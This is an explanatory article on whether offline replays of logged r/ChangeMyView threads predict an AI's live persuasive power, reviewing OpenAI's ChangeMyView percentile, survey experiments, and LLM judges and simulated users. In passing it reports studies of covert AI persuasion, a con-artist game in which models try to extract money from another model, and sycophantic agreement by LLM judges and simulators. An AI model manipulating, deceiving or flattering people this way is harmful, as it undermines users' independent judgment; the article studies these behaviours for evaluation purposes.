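# Can offline replays of logged conversations predict an AI's live persuasive power?

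## What is an offline replay, and what is it supposed to predict?

An offline replay tests how persuasive an AI model is without letting it talk to the people it might persuade. A tester takes a log (a stored record of past conversations), cuts one conversation off at some point, and has the model write the next reply. A human rater or another AI model then scores that reply, which the people in the original conversation never see.

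Replays are inexpensive, developers can rerun them on every new model, and they carry little risk of manipulating anyone. But developers and regulators usually want to know how much the model would change minds after release, when real people answer back, get bored, or never raise the topic. It isn't obvious that they can learn much about that from a replay score.

### How r/ChangeMyView works

Many of these tests draw on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum founded in 2013 that now has about four million members. People post opinions there for others to challenge. A post has a title, usually one sentence starting with "CMV:", followed by the reasoning behind the view (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025, *ARGCMV*). The user who writes it is called the original poster. Moderators require original posters to explain their view in at least 500 characters and to reply promptly to challengers (Tan,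 Niculae and colleagues, 2016, *Winning Arguments*). Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge or question some part of the view.

If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta (Δ or "!delta") and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The forum's rules let any user award a delta (The Next Web, 2019), but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters. In about 70% of the busier threads they studied, the poster awarded no delta.

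*Can AI Change Your View?* is the abstract of a University of Zurich experiment in which AI-written comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones. It includes a condensed version of a typical thread. The poster thinks schools should pay teachers more for teaching subjects that are hard to staff. One commenter objects that this would create a toxic hierarchy. The commenter says a physics teacher would earn more than an equally qualified English teacher, resentment would follow, and pupils would work out which subjects the system values. The poster thanks the commenter for raising factors they had ignored, and awards a delta.

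Another commenter says that supply and demand shouldn't apply to a public good like teaching. The poster isn't persuaded at first and answers that the military already pays extra for scarce skills, such as languages. Someone grants this in a follow-up comment but points out that those jobs come with different responsibilities, whereas all teachers are teachers, and asks why pay shouldn't be raised for everyone. The poster calls this a good argument and gives a second delta.

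It is unclear how much the poster's mind changed. The poster never says the original proposal was wrong, and ends up agreeing that all teachers should earn more, which is compatible with paying physics teachers even more. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) distinguish full reversals from modified views and from concessions that the other side has a point, any of which a delta can mark. They also think deltas almost certainly understate small shifts, since a poster who moves a little may not award one.

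### What the log leaves out

Tan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from the forum, with about 1.26 million posts and comments. The data include who replied to whom and in what order. In the part that Freeborn and colleagues used, every comment has a flag that is 1 if it convinced the poster, 0 if it failed, and empty if the comment is only context.

A log can't show what the same person would have done after a different reply. The comment about the toxic hierarchy looks persuasive because it won a delta, but its effect is the difference between what the poster thought after reading it and what that poster would have thought after reading something else, or nothing. The argument may have changed the poster's mind, or the poster may already have been wavering and would have given a delta to any polite reply. The log would look the same in either case. Statisticians call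 the unseen alternative a counterfactual, and collecting more threads doesn't supply it, because each thread happened only once.

The problem is worse for a new model. The log contains at least one real reaction to the human comment but none to the model's replacement, so the replacement's score has to come from somewhere other than the poster.

The forum data come closest to a counterfactual when several people argue with the same poster. Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with the losing one from the same discussion whose opening reply was closest to the winner's in vocabulary, then looked for what set the two apart. This holds the poster and the original view fixed, but it isn't an experiment. The poster may have read one comment in the light of the other, and timing also matters. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely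 to win a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues rightly disclaim any causal explanation of their findings.

### Four ways to use a log

The most direct approach is to regenerate a reply and have people rate it. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025) reports a test in which each rater saw an r/ChangeMyView post with either a human or an AI-written reply and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. Raters can judge whether an argument is clear, relevant or clever, but they usually don't hold the view it attacks, so it can't change their minds. Their judgement is a surrogate outcome, something a tester measures in place of the thing of interest.

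Researchers can also leave the log unchanged and predict which logged reply won. Given two similar replies to the same post, the best simple method that Tan and colleagues highlight picked the winner 65.1% of the time, against 59.6% for a baseline and 50% for a coin flip. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) applies language models to the same data. Freeborn and colleagues set a related task, in which a model reads part of a discussion and forecasts whether it will lead to a delta. Even after rescaling, the model's forecasts scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast. Success at such tasks would show that a model can recognise persuasion among humans, but not that it can persuade people itself. Strictly speaking, these tasks aren't replays, since the model adds nothing to the conversation.

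A third option is to have one model write the persuasive reply and another play the original poster, then check whether the simulated poster changes its position. This allows long exchanges, which raters could provide only by becoming participants themselves. However, the results show how people would respond only to the extent that the model imitates them accurately.

The last method keeps people's real reactions to the logged replies and reweights them. Suppose an old chatbot answered posts about wages with a personal story one time in ten, and a new one would do so two times in ten. An analyst can estimate how the new chatbot would fare by counting the outcome of each logged personal story twice and the outcomes of other replies slightly less than once. This method can't account for replies the old chatbot never gave, because they have no logged outcomes. On a forum, the analyst also doesn't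 know what weights to use, because nobody knows how likely a given commenter was to write a given sentence.

### Meeting the message, taking it in, changing

Live persuasive power is the change in attitudes or behaviour that deploying a system causes, compared with not deploying it. The definition covers everyone the deployment could have reached, including people who never had a persuasive conversation.

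Psychologists and political scientists have long broken persuasion into stages. William McGuire counted twelve, from exposure to the message through to acting on it, in the summary by The Communication Initiative. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, work with two that they take from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must receive a message before accepting it. For judging offline tests, three are convenient. A person meets the message, takes it in, and changes. If people who miss either of the first two steps don't change at all, then

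live persuasive power = (share who meet the message) × (share of those who take it in) × (average change among those who take it in).

This simplification leaves out, for instance, people who hear the argument from a friend. But it shows that a small number at any step in the chain lowers the whole product.

The share of people who encounter the message can be very small. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar to anyone who chatted with their bot. It reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of under 1%.

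The available methods form a rough ladder, with more of the chain in view towards the top.

| Method | Who reacts | Meets | Takes in | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live deployment with a comparison group | Users | Observed | Partly observed | Observed |
| Survey experiment | Recruited participants | Arranged by the researcher | Encouraged by pay and instructions | Observed |
| Reweighted log | People in the log | As it happened under the old system | As it happened under the old system | Observed, for logged replies only |
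| Replay with a simulated person | A language model | Not observed | Not observed | Simulated |
| Replay with raters | Raters | Not observed | Raters read it, the target doesn't | Replaced by an opinion |
| Predicting the logged winner | Nobody new | Not observed | Not observed | Past deltas, for past replies |

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to read a message or hold a conversation on a set topic, assign the rest to something else, and ask everyone about their attitudes. Because assignment is random, researchers can use the second group's attitudes to estimate what the first group would otherwise have thought. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models this way. The design measures persuasion on the condition that a persuasive conversation takes place, as *Eight weeks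 of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out. It doesn't test whether that conversation would have happened outside the experiment.

Survey experiments have also mostly measured only attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) went further and recorded whether participants signed real petitions. Live deployment is the strongest test only if some comparable people go without the persuasive system, since otherwise it produces only another log of conversations.

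Replays give direct evidence of what the model writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether those tactics work, and a replay is well suited to measuring the first. A tester can also run old chats through a new model and count how often it brings up a given topic, which gives some evidence of whether people would encounter a message. But it is a mistake to treat a score for the text as a measure of its effect.

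### Ordering, size and thresholds

People use persuasion scores to rank models by persuasiveness, to estimate how large an effect a model would have, or to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI used its scores both to compare models and to conclude that o3-mini was below the company's "high" risk level for persuasion.

A replay score can rank models correctly and still be far off on how many people each one will persuade. Suppose model A scores 20 in a replay test and model B scores 10, and the testers take these scores to mean the percentage of users whose minds each model would change. Each model then goes live to 1,000 users, but only 200 of them reach the topic, and only half of those read the reply carefully. Even if the scores are exactly right for the remaining 100, A changes 20 minds and B changes 10, a tenth of what the testers expected.

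The test ranked the two models correctly and got the ratio between them right. But if its scores are read as forecasts for 1,000 users, they come to 200 and 100 changed minds, when the actual numbers were 20 and 10. A regulator who relied on those forecasts and set a limit of 50 per 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that both models exceeded it.

The replay ranking held because the same share of each model's users got onto the topic. If B were more pleasant to talk to, so that 600 of its users got onto the topic instead of 200, it would change 30 minds to A's 20. The replay ranking would then be wrong, even though the test scored every reply correctly.

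A tenfold gap is plausible. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in the sample). Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use moved them by 0.034, though 40% of the treated users never encountered the message.

Errors in the size of an effect can also change which option looks better. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with campaign videos. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real YouTube advertising. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. To be conservative, they used 1%, which put the video at about $100 per persuaded voter, against $48 to $74 for a chatbot, whose survey effect they did not reduce. With the median answer, the video would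 cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making the chatbot much more expensive than the video instead of cheaper.

Testing whether an effect exceeds a threshold can tolerate a little more error than estimating its size. If testers knew that a replay always overstated live effects, a score well below the threshold would be reassuring even if it was inaccurate, though a score above it would settle little. This works only if they know whether the replay overstates or understates live effects. In everyday use, fewer people see the message, which lowers live effects. But Velez and colleagues also note that real users know their chatbot, often trust it, and may return to it for weeks, all of which could raise live effects. A replay that scores a single reply to a stranger leaves out both the lower exposure and the user's history with the chatbot.

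## How do existing benchmarks turn archived discussions into a persuasion score?

The best-known persuasion score built from archived discussions is OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation. OpenAI reported it in several system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) between September 2024 and February 2025, and used it to help assess each model's risk.

In OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, the company presents the test as a direct measure of persuasiveness and argumentative reasoning. It has five steps:

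1. Testers collect existing posts from r/ChangeMyView. OpenAI's example is a post arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default, because shoes carry dirt and germs.
2. They collect persuasive human replies to serve as a baseline.
3. They prompt the model to write replies that try to change the original poster's mind.
4. Human raters see a post with either a human or an AI reply, and grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
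5. The testers gather 3,000 of these grades and compare the two groups.

OpenAI then converts the grades into a percentile. If M is the grade of a randomly chosen model reply and H is the grade of a randomly chosen human reply, then

percentile = probability that M is greater than H.

A score of 80 means the model's reply has an 80% chance of getting the higher grade, not that the model changed the minds of 80% of readers.

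With only five grades, many pairs will tie, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts ties. Suppose a model writes exactly as well as people do, and both sets of grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A fifth of the pairs tie and the two sides split the rest, so the model scores 40% if only outright wins count and 50% if each tie counts as half a win. A score around 40% could mean that a model is worse than people or that it is level with them.

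### Which humans is the model compared with?

OpenAI describes the human baseline in two ways. In its list of steps, the baseline consists of persuasive replies, presumably ones that won a delta. In its definition of the percentile, the baseline is a randomly selected human reply. Both descriptions could be true if the testers drew at random from a pool of persuasive replies. But the score would then rank the model only among successful replies, while OpenAI presents it as a ranking among humans in general. Ars Technica (2025), in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, took the baseline to be "random humans".

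The choice of baseline could determine whether a model counts as clearly superhuman. Suppose one reply in twenty wins a delta, and raters grade a model's replies above every losing reply and half of the winning ones. The model would score 97.5 against all replies, above the 95th percentile that OpenAI treats as the mark of clearly superhuman performance, but only 50 against winning replies alone.

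Neither baseline supports OpenAI's conclusion that its models did not outperform top human writers, because the procedure does not identify top writers. A later study with live participants did compare AI systems with human experts. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the AI systems were more persuasive than experts who chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Coached experts could tie with an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message lengths. The ChangeMyView test can't measure the effect of speed, because raters see only finished replies.

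### The scores

OpenAI's figures changed between reports, including for models that were already public.

| Model | September 2024 card | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | about 80–90 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | about 80–90 |
| o1 | not tested | high 80s |
| o3-mini | not tested | 82 |

The later figures for GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini come from Ars Technica. The ranges for GPT-4o and o1-preview come from the December card for the full o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI warned in that card that results might differ slightly from September's, because it had since updated GPT-4o and was testing the final version of o1-preview.

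That doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's score fell by 12 points. A tougher human baseline would lower every model's score, but o1-mini's rose by about 8 points. Whatever the cause, the 38 and the 81.8 come from different versions of the test, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of progress.

The test can probably separate a weak model from a strong one, since GPT-3.5 came last by a wide margin in both sets of results. It is less reliable for close comparisons. OpenAI's September chart covers six model versions. If the 3,000 grades were split evenly between those and the human baseline, each would have about 430, and sampling error alone would be roughly three points either way. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was less than four points.

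OpenAI's main evidence that its rankings were robust was a second test that gave nearly the same order. In that test, people read two short political messages from different models and picked the more persuasive one. The safety-trained o1-preview came first in both tests, followed by GPT-4o and then o1-preview without its safety training. This is decent evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke of one set of posts. But both tests rely on people's opinions of a text, so any error that comes from asking for opinions would affect both. The second test's results were also not very stable. In December 2024, raters preferred o1 (before safety training) to GPT-4o 47.1% of the time, but in the January 2025 card for o3-mini, OpenAI put o1 ahead, at 53.3%. A change in either model could account for the switch.

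### What a 90% win rate can mean

Suppose raters grade ten human replies and ten model replies. Every human reply gets a 3, while nine of the model replies get a 4 and one gets a 2. If testers pair the replies at random, the model's reply gets the higher grade in 90% of pairs.

The test doesn't measure how many minds an AI with a given grade would change. The table gives two invented possibilities, in minds changed per 1,000 readers.

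| | If minds rarely change | If minds change easily |
|---|---|---|
| Reply graded 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Reply graded 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Reply graded 4 | 2 | 300 |
| **Average human reply** | **1** | **100** |
| **Average model reply** | **1.8** | **275** |

The grades and the 90% win rate are the same in both columns, but the model changes the minds of fewer than two in a thousand readers in one column and more than a quarter in the other. Raters might also reward polish that doesn't persuade anyone, so that a 4 changes no more minds than a 3. The model would then persuade slightly fewer readers than the humans it outscores 90% of the time, because of its one poor reply.

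The percentile also discards information in the grades, since beating a 3 with a 4 counts the same as beating a 1 with a 5. It is capped too, so once a model wins nearly every comparison, a successor that is twice as persuasive can't score much higher. OpenAI's newer models, from GPT-4o to o3-mini, all scored between about 80 and 90. That might mean that persuasiveness had levelled off, or only that the scale had little room left.

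So the percentile can at best rank models. Yet OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk "medium" on the grounds that its arguments are about as persuasive as human writing but don't beat top writers. Inferring a level of risk from a win rate requires an estimate of how many people a higher-graded reply would sway, which the test doesn't provide.

### Benchmarks that use recorded outcomes

Other researchers use reactions already in the archive instead of grades. Tan and colleagues' prediction task is to pick which of two similar replies won a delta. The person whose view was at stake decides the outcome, which is an advantage over a rater's opinion.

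Their design also compares replies to the same post. OpenAI's definition, as worded, allows the two replies to come from different posts, which can change the win rate a lot. Suppose a model's reply always gets one grade more than the human reply to the same post, but some posts are harder to answer than others, so the human grades are spread evenly from 1 to 4. The model wins every comparison within a post, but it wins only 62.5% of the time if testers draw the two replies at random from any posts, because its reply to a hard post is often compared with a human reply to an easy one.

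In their forecasting task, Freeborn and colleagues used a broader definition of success, counting a delta anywhere later in the thread, whoever earned it. They also labelled the replies by rhetorical strategy and found that conceding points and showing empathy were associated with more deltas. Challenging the poster's assumptions was associated with fewer, as was using logic and evidence, though more weakly.

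The test's stated purpose is to see whether a model can devise "an effective rebuttal or novel argument", but a rater who looks for a strong rebuttal may be rewarding the kind of reply that did worse on the forum. However, the evidence is only correlational. Commenters may make concessions when a poster is already changing their mind, and argue harder when the poster resists.

PersuasionBench measures persuasion by engagement rather than by changed views. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, looked for pairs of tweets that the same account had posted close together, with similar content but different wording, where one got far more likes than the other. A model can be asked to pick the tweet that got more likes, or to rewrite the other one to get more. Because the account, period and subject are roughly the same within each pair,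 it is more plausible that the wording caused the difference in likes.

Here, though, success means likes. People often like a post because they already agree with it, so a tweet could score very well without changing anyone's mind. Likes also depend on how many people the platform showed each tweet to. The rewriting task has the same gap as a replay, since a rewritten tweet has no likes of its own.

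### Why OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk

In its February 2025 system card for *deep research*, a slow and costly model that browses the web and writes long reports, OpenAI still listed the ChangeMyView evaluation. But it added that the model would suit a mass persuasion campaign poorly, since anyone running one would want something cheaper, faster and less wordy. It also announced that it was rethinking how to assess real-world persuasion, which depends on how content is personalised, how widely it spreads and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its platform often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, but a single reply to an archived post involves neither.

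Later that month, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for GPT-4.5 without ChangeMyView results. Two games remained, both played against another AI model, GPT-4o. In one, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of GPT-4o. In the other, it tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a code word. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of the con-artist games, more than any other model, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research collected more money overall, 21% of what was available, so which model was more persuasive depends on whether one counts payments or dollars.

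The con-artist game and the ChangeMyView test had also produced conflicting results in September 2024. In the game, safety training cut o1-preview's rate of receiving payments from 25.8% to 11.6%, mainly because the trained model refused to take part. After the same training, its ChangeMyView percentile rose from 75.7 to 81.8. Safety training may have reduced the model's willingness to con someone without reducing its ability to persuade, which is a reason to measure willingness and ability separately.

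In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets the dangerous capabilities it tests for before release and the safeguards they require. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and argued that many of the related problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

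OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would still address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Several critics objected to OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, who thought the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when models were getting more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their policies just as models came close to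 posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", the framework's label for risks that need more study before the company can track them.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found the change reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a model helping with a chemical attack.

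He is right that the risk is hard to measure, as the ChangeMyView test illustrates. But a risk that is hard to measure may still be large, so the difficulty is a better reason to replace the test than to drop the category. Monitoring after release does let investigators see repeated contact and coordinated campaigns, which no replay contains. Without a comparison group, though, they can't tell how far these changed anyone's opinions.

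### What developers test in 2026

OpenAI still has risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework. The document also sets tiers for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This commits the company to judging thresholds again, the use of a persuasion score for which the ChangeMyView percentile was least suited.

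Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For the 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, DeepMind researchers tested a model in live conversations with recruited participants rather than on archived threads.

Anthropic's older *Measuring Model Persuasiveness* (2024) didn't use archived discussions either. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it written by a person or a Claude model, and then rated their agreement again. The score was the size of the shift. Newer generations of Claude scored higher than older ones of the same class, and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest at the time, did about as well as human writers. Because participants reported their own views, this score is closer to measuring a changed mind than a grade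 from 1 to 5 is, though people may also shift their second answer because they can tell what the study is about.

Those results are several model generations out of date. In the 2026 study that Clark describes, which was not a developer's release test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers also measured real donations to Save the Children, which cost people more than stating an opinion. They found AI nearly three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

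## Can raters or language models stand in for the person being persuaded?

Replays replace the original poster with a human rater, a language model judging the replies, or a language model playing the poster. None of these reproduces one person's reaction well. Language models can be better at estimating the average reaction of many people, provided their errors aren't all in the same direction.

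### Human raters

Health campaigners have long chosen between draft advertisements by showing them to people, asking how persuasive or convincing each one is, and running the one with the highest rating.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested whether people's ratings of persuasiveness identify the more effective message. He gathered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived persuasiveness and actual effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sampling error is about eight points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 66%. O'Keefe also compared how the two measures ranked the messages within each of 35 studies, and found an average correlation of about zero.

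Several health-communication researchers defended the ratings that year. One reply cited successful public health campaigns. But a campaign's success doesn't show that the rejected advertisements would have done worse than the chosen ones.

Other support comes from correlations. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people found a message and how they responded to it. As *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* explains, critics object that this correlation is between people and need not hold between messages. An invented example shows how one correlation can exist without the other.

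| Reader | Reply | Rating | Shift in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | A | 5 | 3 |
| Stubborn | A | 3 | 0 |
| Open-minded | B | 4 | 4 |
| Stubborn | B | 2 | 1 |

Across the four readers, ratings and shifts have a correlation of 0.71, but reply A has the higher average rating (4 against 3) while reply B shifts views more (2.5 against 1.5). The correlation arises because open-minded readers both give higher ratings and change their views more, whichever reply they see. Similarly, a smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and will probably smoke less afterwards, even if the advertisement did nothing. Statisticians have stricter tests than correlation for accepting a surrogate outcome.

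The best recent evidence for ratings is a randomised trial with 1,514 American adolescents. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues showed some of them anti-vaping advertisements and the rest control videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit, and the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping at the last. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted* treats this as evidence against critics of ratings. The trial shows that ratings can distinguish a working campaign from a control, but it didn't test whether they can pick the better of two anti-vaping advertisements. A developer comparing two models faces that second task, because both models' texts are meant to persuade.

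Picking the more persuasive of two messages is hard for any judge because messages usually differ so little. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical choice had a correlation of only about 0.10 with persuasiveness. When two messages are nearly equal, even a good judge will often pick the wrong one, especially if the study that measured their effects was small. Raters might therefore do better than O'Keefe's 58% when comparing a weak model with a strong one.

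Asking people about the issue seems to work better than asking them about the message. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another of O'Keefe's meta-analyses, which covered studies comparing two messages on several outcomes. The message that did better on participants' own attitudes also did better on their behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and the message that did better on their intentions also did better on their behaviour in 102 of 109 (94%). These figures may slightly overstate how well attitude measures predict behaviour, since chance differences between the two groups of participants would affect both. Still, they support measuring shifts in readers' own views, as Anthropic's older test did.

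A replay can't easily do this, since its raters seldom hold the view the AI is arguing against. This also makes them unlike the raters in most studies, who usually come from the message's intended audience.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon, and a tester can tell it to hold any opinion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models' verdicts match those of real posters.

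The researchers used r/ChangeMyView discussions that Tan and colleagues had collected. They kept posts where a direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion, and paired each winning reply with a random losing reply to the same post. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. They told each of eight models that it was the original poster, showed it the post and one reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. A "substantial adjustment" counted as a change.

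The models were wrong on 41.1% to 46.1% of replies. Since half of the replies had won a delta, guessing would be wrong on 50%. Chen and colleagues summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement here is 50%, however often a model answers yes. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, agreed with the posters on 58.9% of replies, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178. The older GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 0.079.

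By the same figures, if GPT-5.5 used its verdicts to pick the winning reply in each pair, and chose at random when both got the same verdict, it would be right 58.9% of the time. That is about the rate O'Keefe found for human ratings of messages, and less than the 65.1% that a simple method reached on Tan and colleagues' own pairs in 2016. The comparison is rough, because the pairs differ and a yes-or-no verdict discards a lot of information. GPT-5.5 might do better if it saw both replies at once.

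The models had similar error rates but made very different kinds of error. The table gives the share of replies that each model marked as persuasive, calculated from the errors that Chen and colleagues report.

| Judge | Role | Marked persuasive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posters | – | 50% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | Poster | 32.5% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Poster | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Poster | 79.6% | 45.6% |
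| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Observer | 20.4% | 46.8% |

The last row comes from a second version of the test, in which the model was an outside observer predicting whether the poster would change their mind. All eight models were harder to convince in that role. Chen and colleagues suspect the difference comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it, since the argument is addressed to the model only when it plays the poster.

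The same model, reading the same replies, estimated that either 80% or 20% of them persuaded, depending on its role. This makes its judgments a very poor basis for estimating the size of an effect. A tester could move a persuasive system to either side of a danger threshold by rewording the judge's instructions. MiniMax got the overall share almost exactly right, but random 50/50 guessing would have done the same, and MiniMax gave the same answer in three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies.

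### Where people and models part ways

People and models responded to some of the same features. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both, and both were harder to persuade when the original post was long or categorical.

People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to novelty. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the post's were more likely to earn a delta from a person and less likely to earn one from a model. People also responded to confident wording, which made no reliable difference to models. Replies that used words like "we" and "our" did worse with models but not with people. Models were also more likely to change their view when the original post often used "I" and "my", although this didn't predict whether real posters changed theirs.

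Chen and colleagues also labelled the replies by type of appeal. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. These replies made up only 1% of the data, or about 60 replies, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Their abstract also lists formatting, such as bullet points, among the things that models favour. The evidence for this is weak, since the estimated association was slightly larger for people than for models. It was statistically significant only for the models, whose analysis pooled the judgements of all eight.

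A test that uses these judges could therefore rank the wrong model higher. For example, a judge may prefer a model that stays close to the poster's framing when the poster would prefer one that raises a consideration they hadn't thought of.

### Why the models agree with one another

Any two of the models agreed with each other (kappa 0.190 to 0.548) more than either did with the posters. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that language models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

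That probably explains part of the gap, but some of it would remain even if the models were excellent judges. If half of all replies would persuade 60% of the people who might have written the post, and the other half would persuade 40%, a perfect judge would answer yes to the first kind and no to the second. It would still match the actual poster only 60% of the time, a kappa of 0.2, because the rest depends on who the poster is. Two perfect judges would agree with each other every time, a kappa of 1.

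A kappa of 0.178 could mean that GPT-5.5 is a poor judge, or that nobody could do much better from the text alone. Having human readers guess the same outcomes would help settle this, but the study didn't do that. The labels are also noisy, because a reply without a delta may have started a change of mind that a later comment finished. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post.

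Noise can't explain the split over novelty, since random errors wouldn't reverse a preference. Adding more models to a panel of judges averages out their individual quirks, but not a dislike of unfamiliar material that most of them share. This bias is also a problem when a model picks replies before anyone sees them, as the Zurich experimenters had one do, because it may discard the replies that would have worked best on people.

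### Simulated people who answer back

When a model plays the poster for a whole conversation, the test's accuracy depends on how well the model imitates the poster. The most detailed 2026 comparisons of real and simulated users cover ordinary chatbot use and programming rather than persuasion.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave.

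The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real users did, and the chatbot strengths estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.98. That is encouraging, though four chatbots are very few points for a correlation. In an easier version, where the simulated users read the real participants' conversations instead of holding their own, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two chatbots swapped places.

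The results were much worse for individuals. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Simulated users that held their own conversations scored 0.11, meaning they ordered about 56% of pairs the same way as their human counterparts. Those that read the real conversations scored 0.22, or 61%. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but participants' rankings matched their own numerical ratings more closely, with a tau of 0.57, or about 79%.

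Some of the simulated users' errors would be serious in a persuasion test:

- They ranked whichever chatbot came first in their input as the best 44.9% of the time, and the last one 7.2% of the time. Random ordering should give each position 25%, and real users stayed close to that.
- They flattered and agreed with the chatbot far more than people did, scoring 3.41 on a ten-point scale of sycophancy against 1.18. A simulated poster with this habit would probably concede too easily.
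- They preferred safe, familiar subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, which are the kinds of subject that worry people about political persuasion.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, with fairly simple instructions, but newer simulators also behave differently from real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real chatbot users. It sorted conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, on a scale where 0 means identical. Two sets of real users doing coding tasks were 0.03 apart. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.25 away from real users on coding and 0.47 on writing. Larger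 models weren't reliably better, but mixing simulators with different habits brought the overall spread closer to that of real users.

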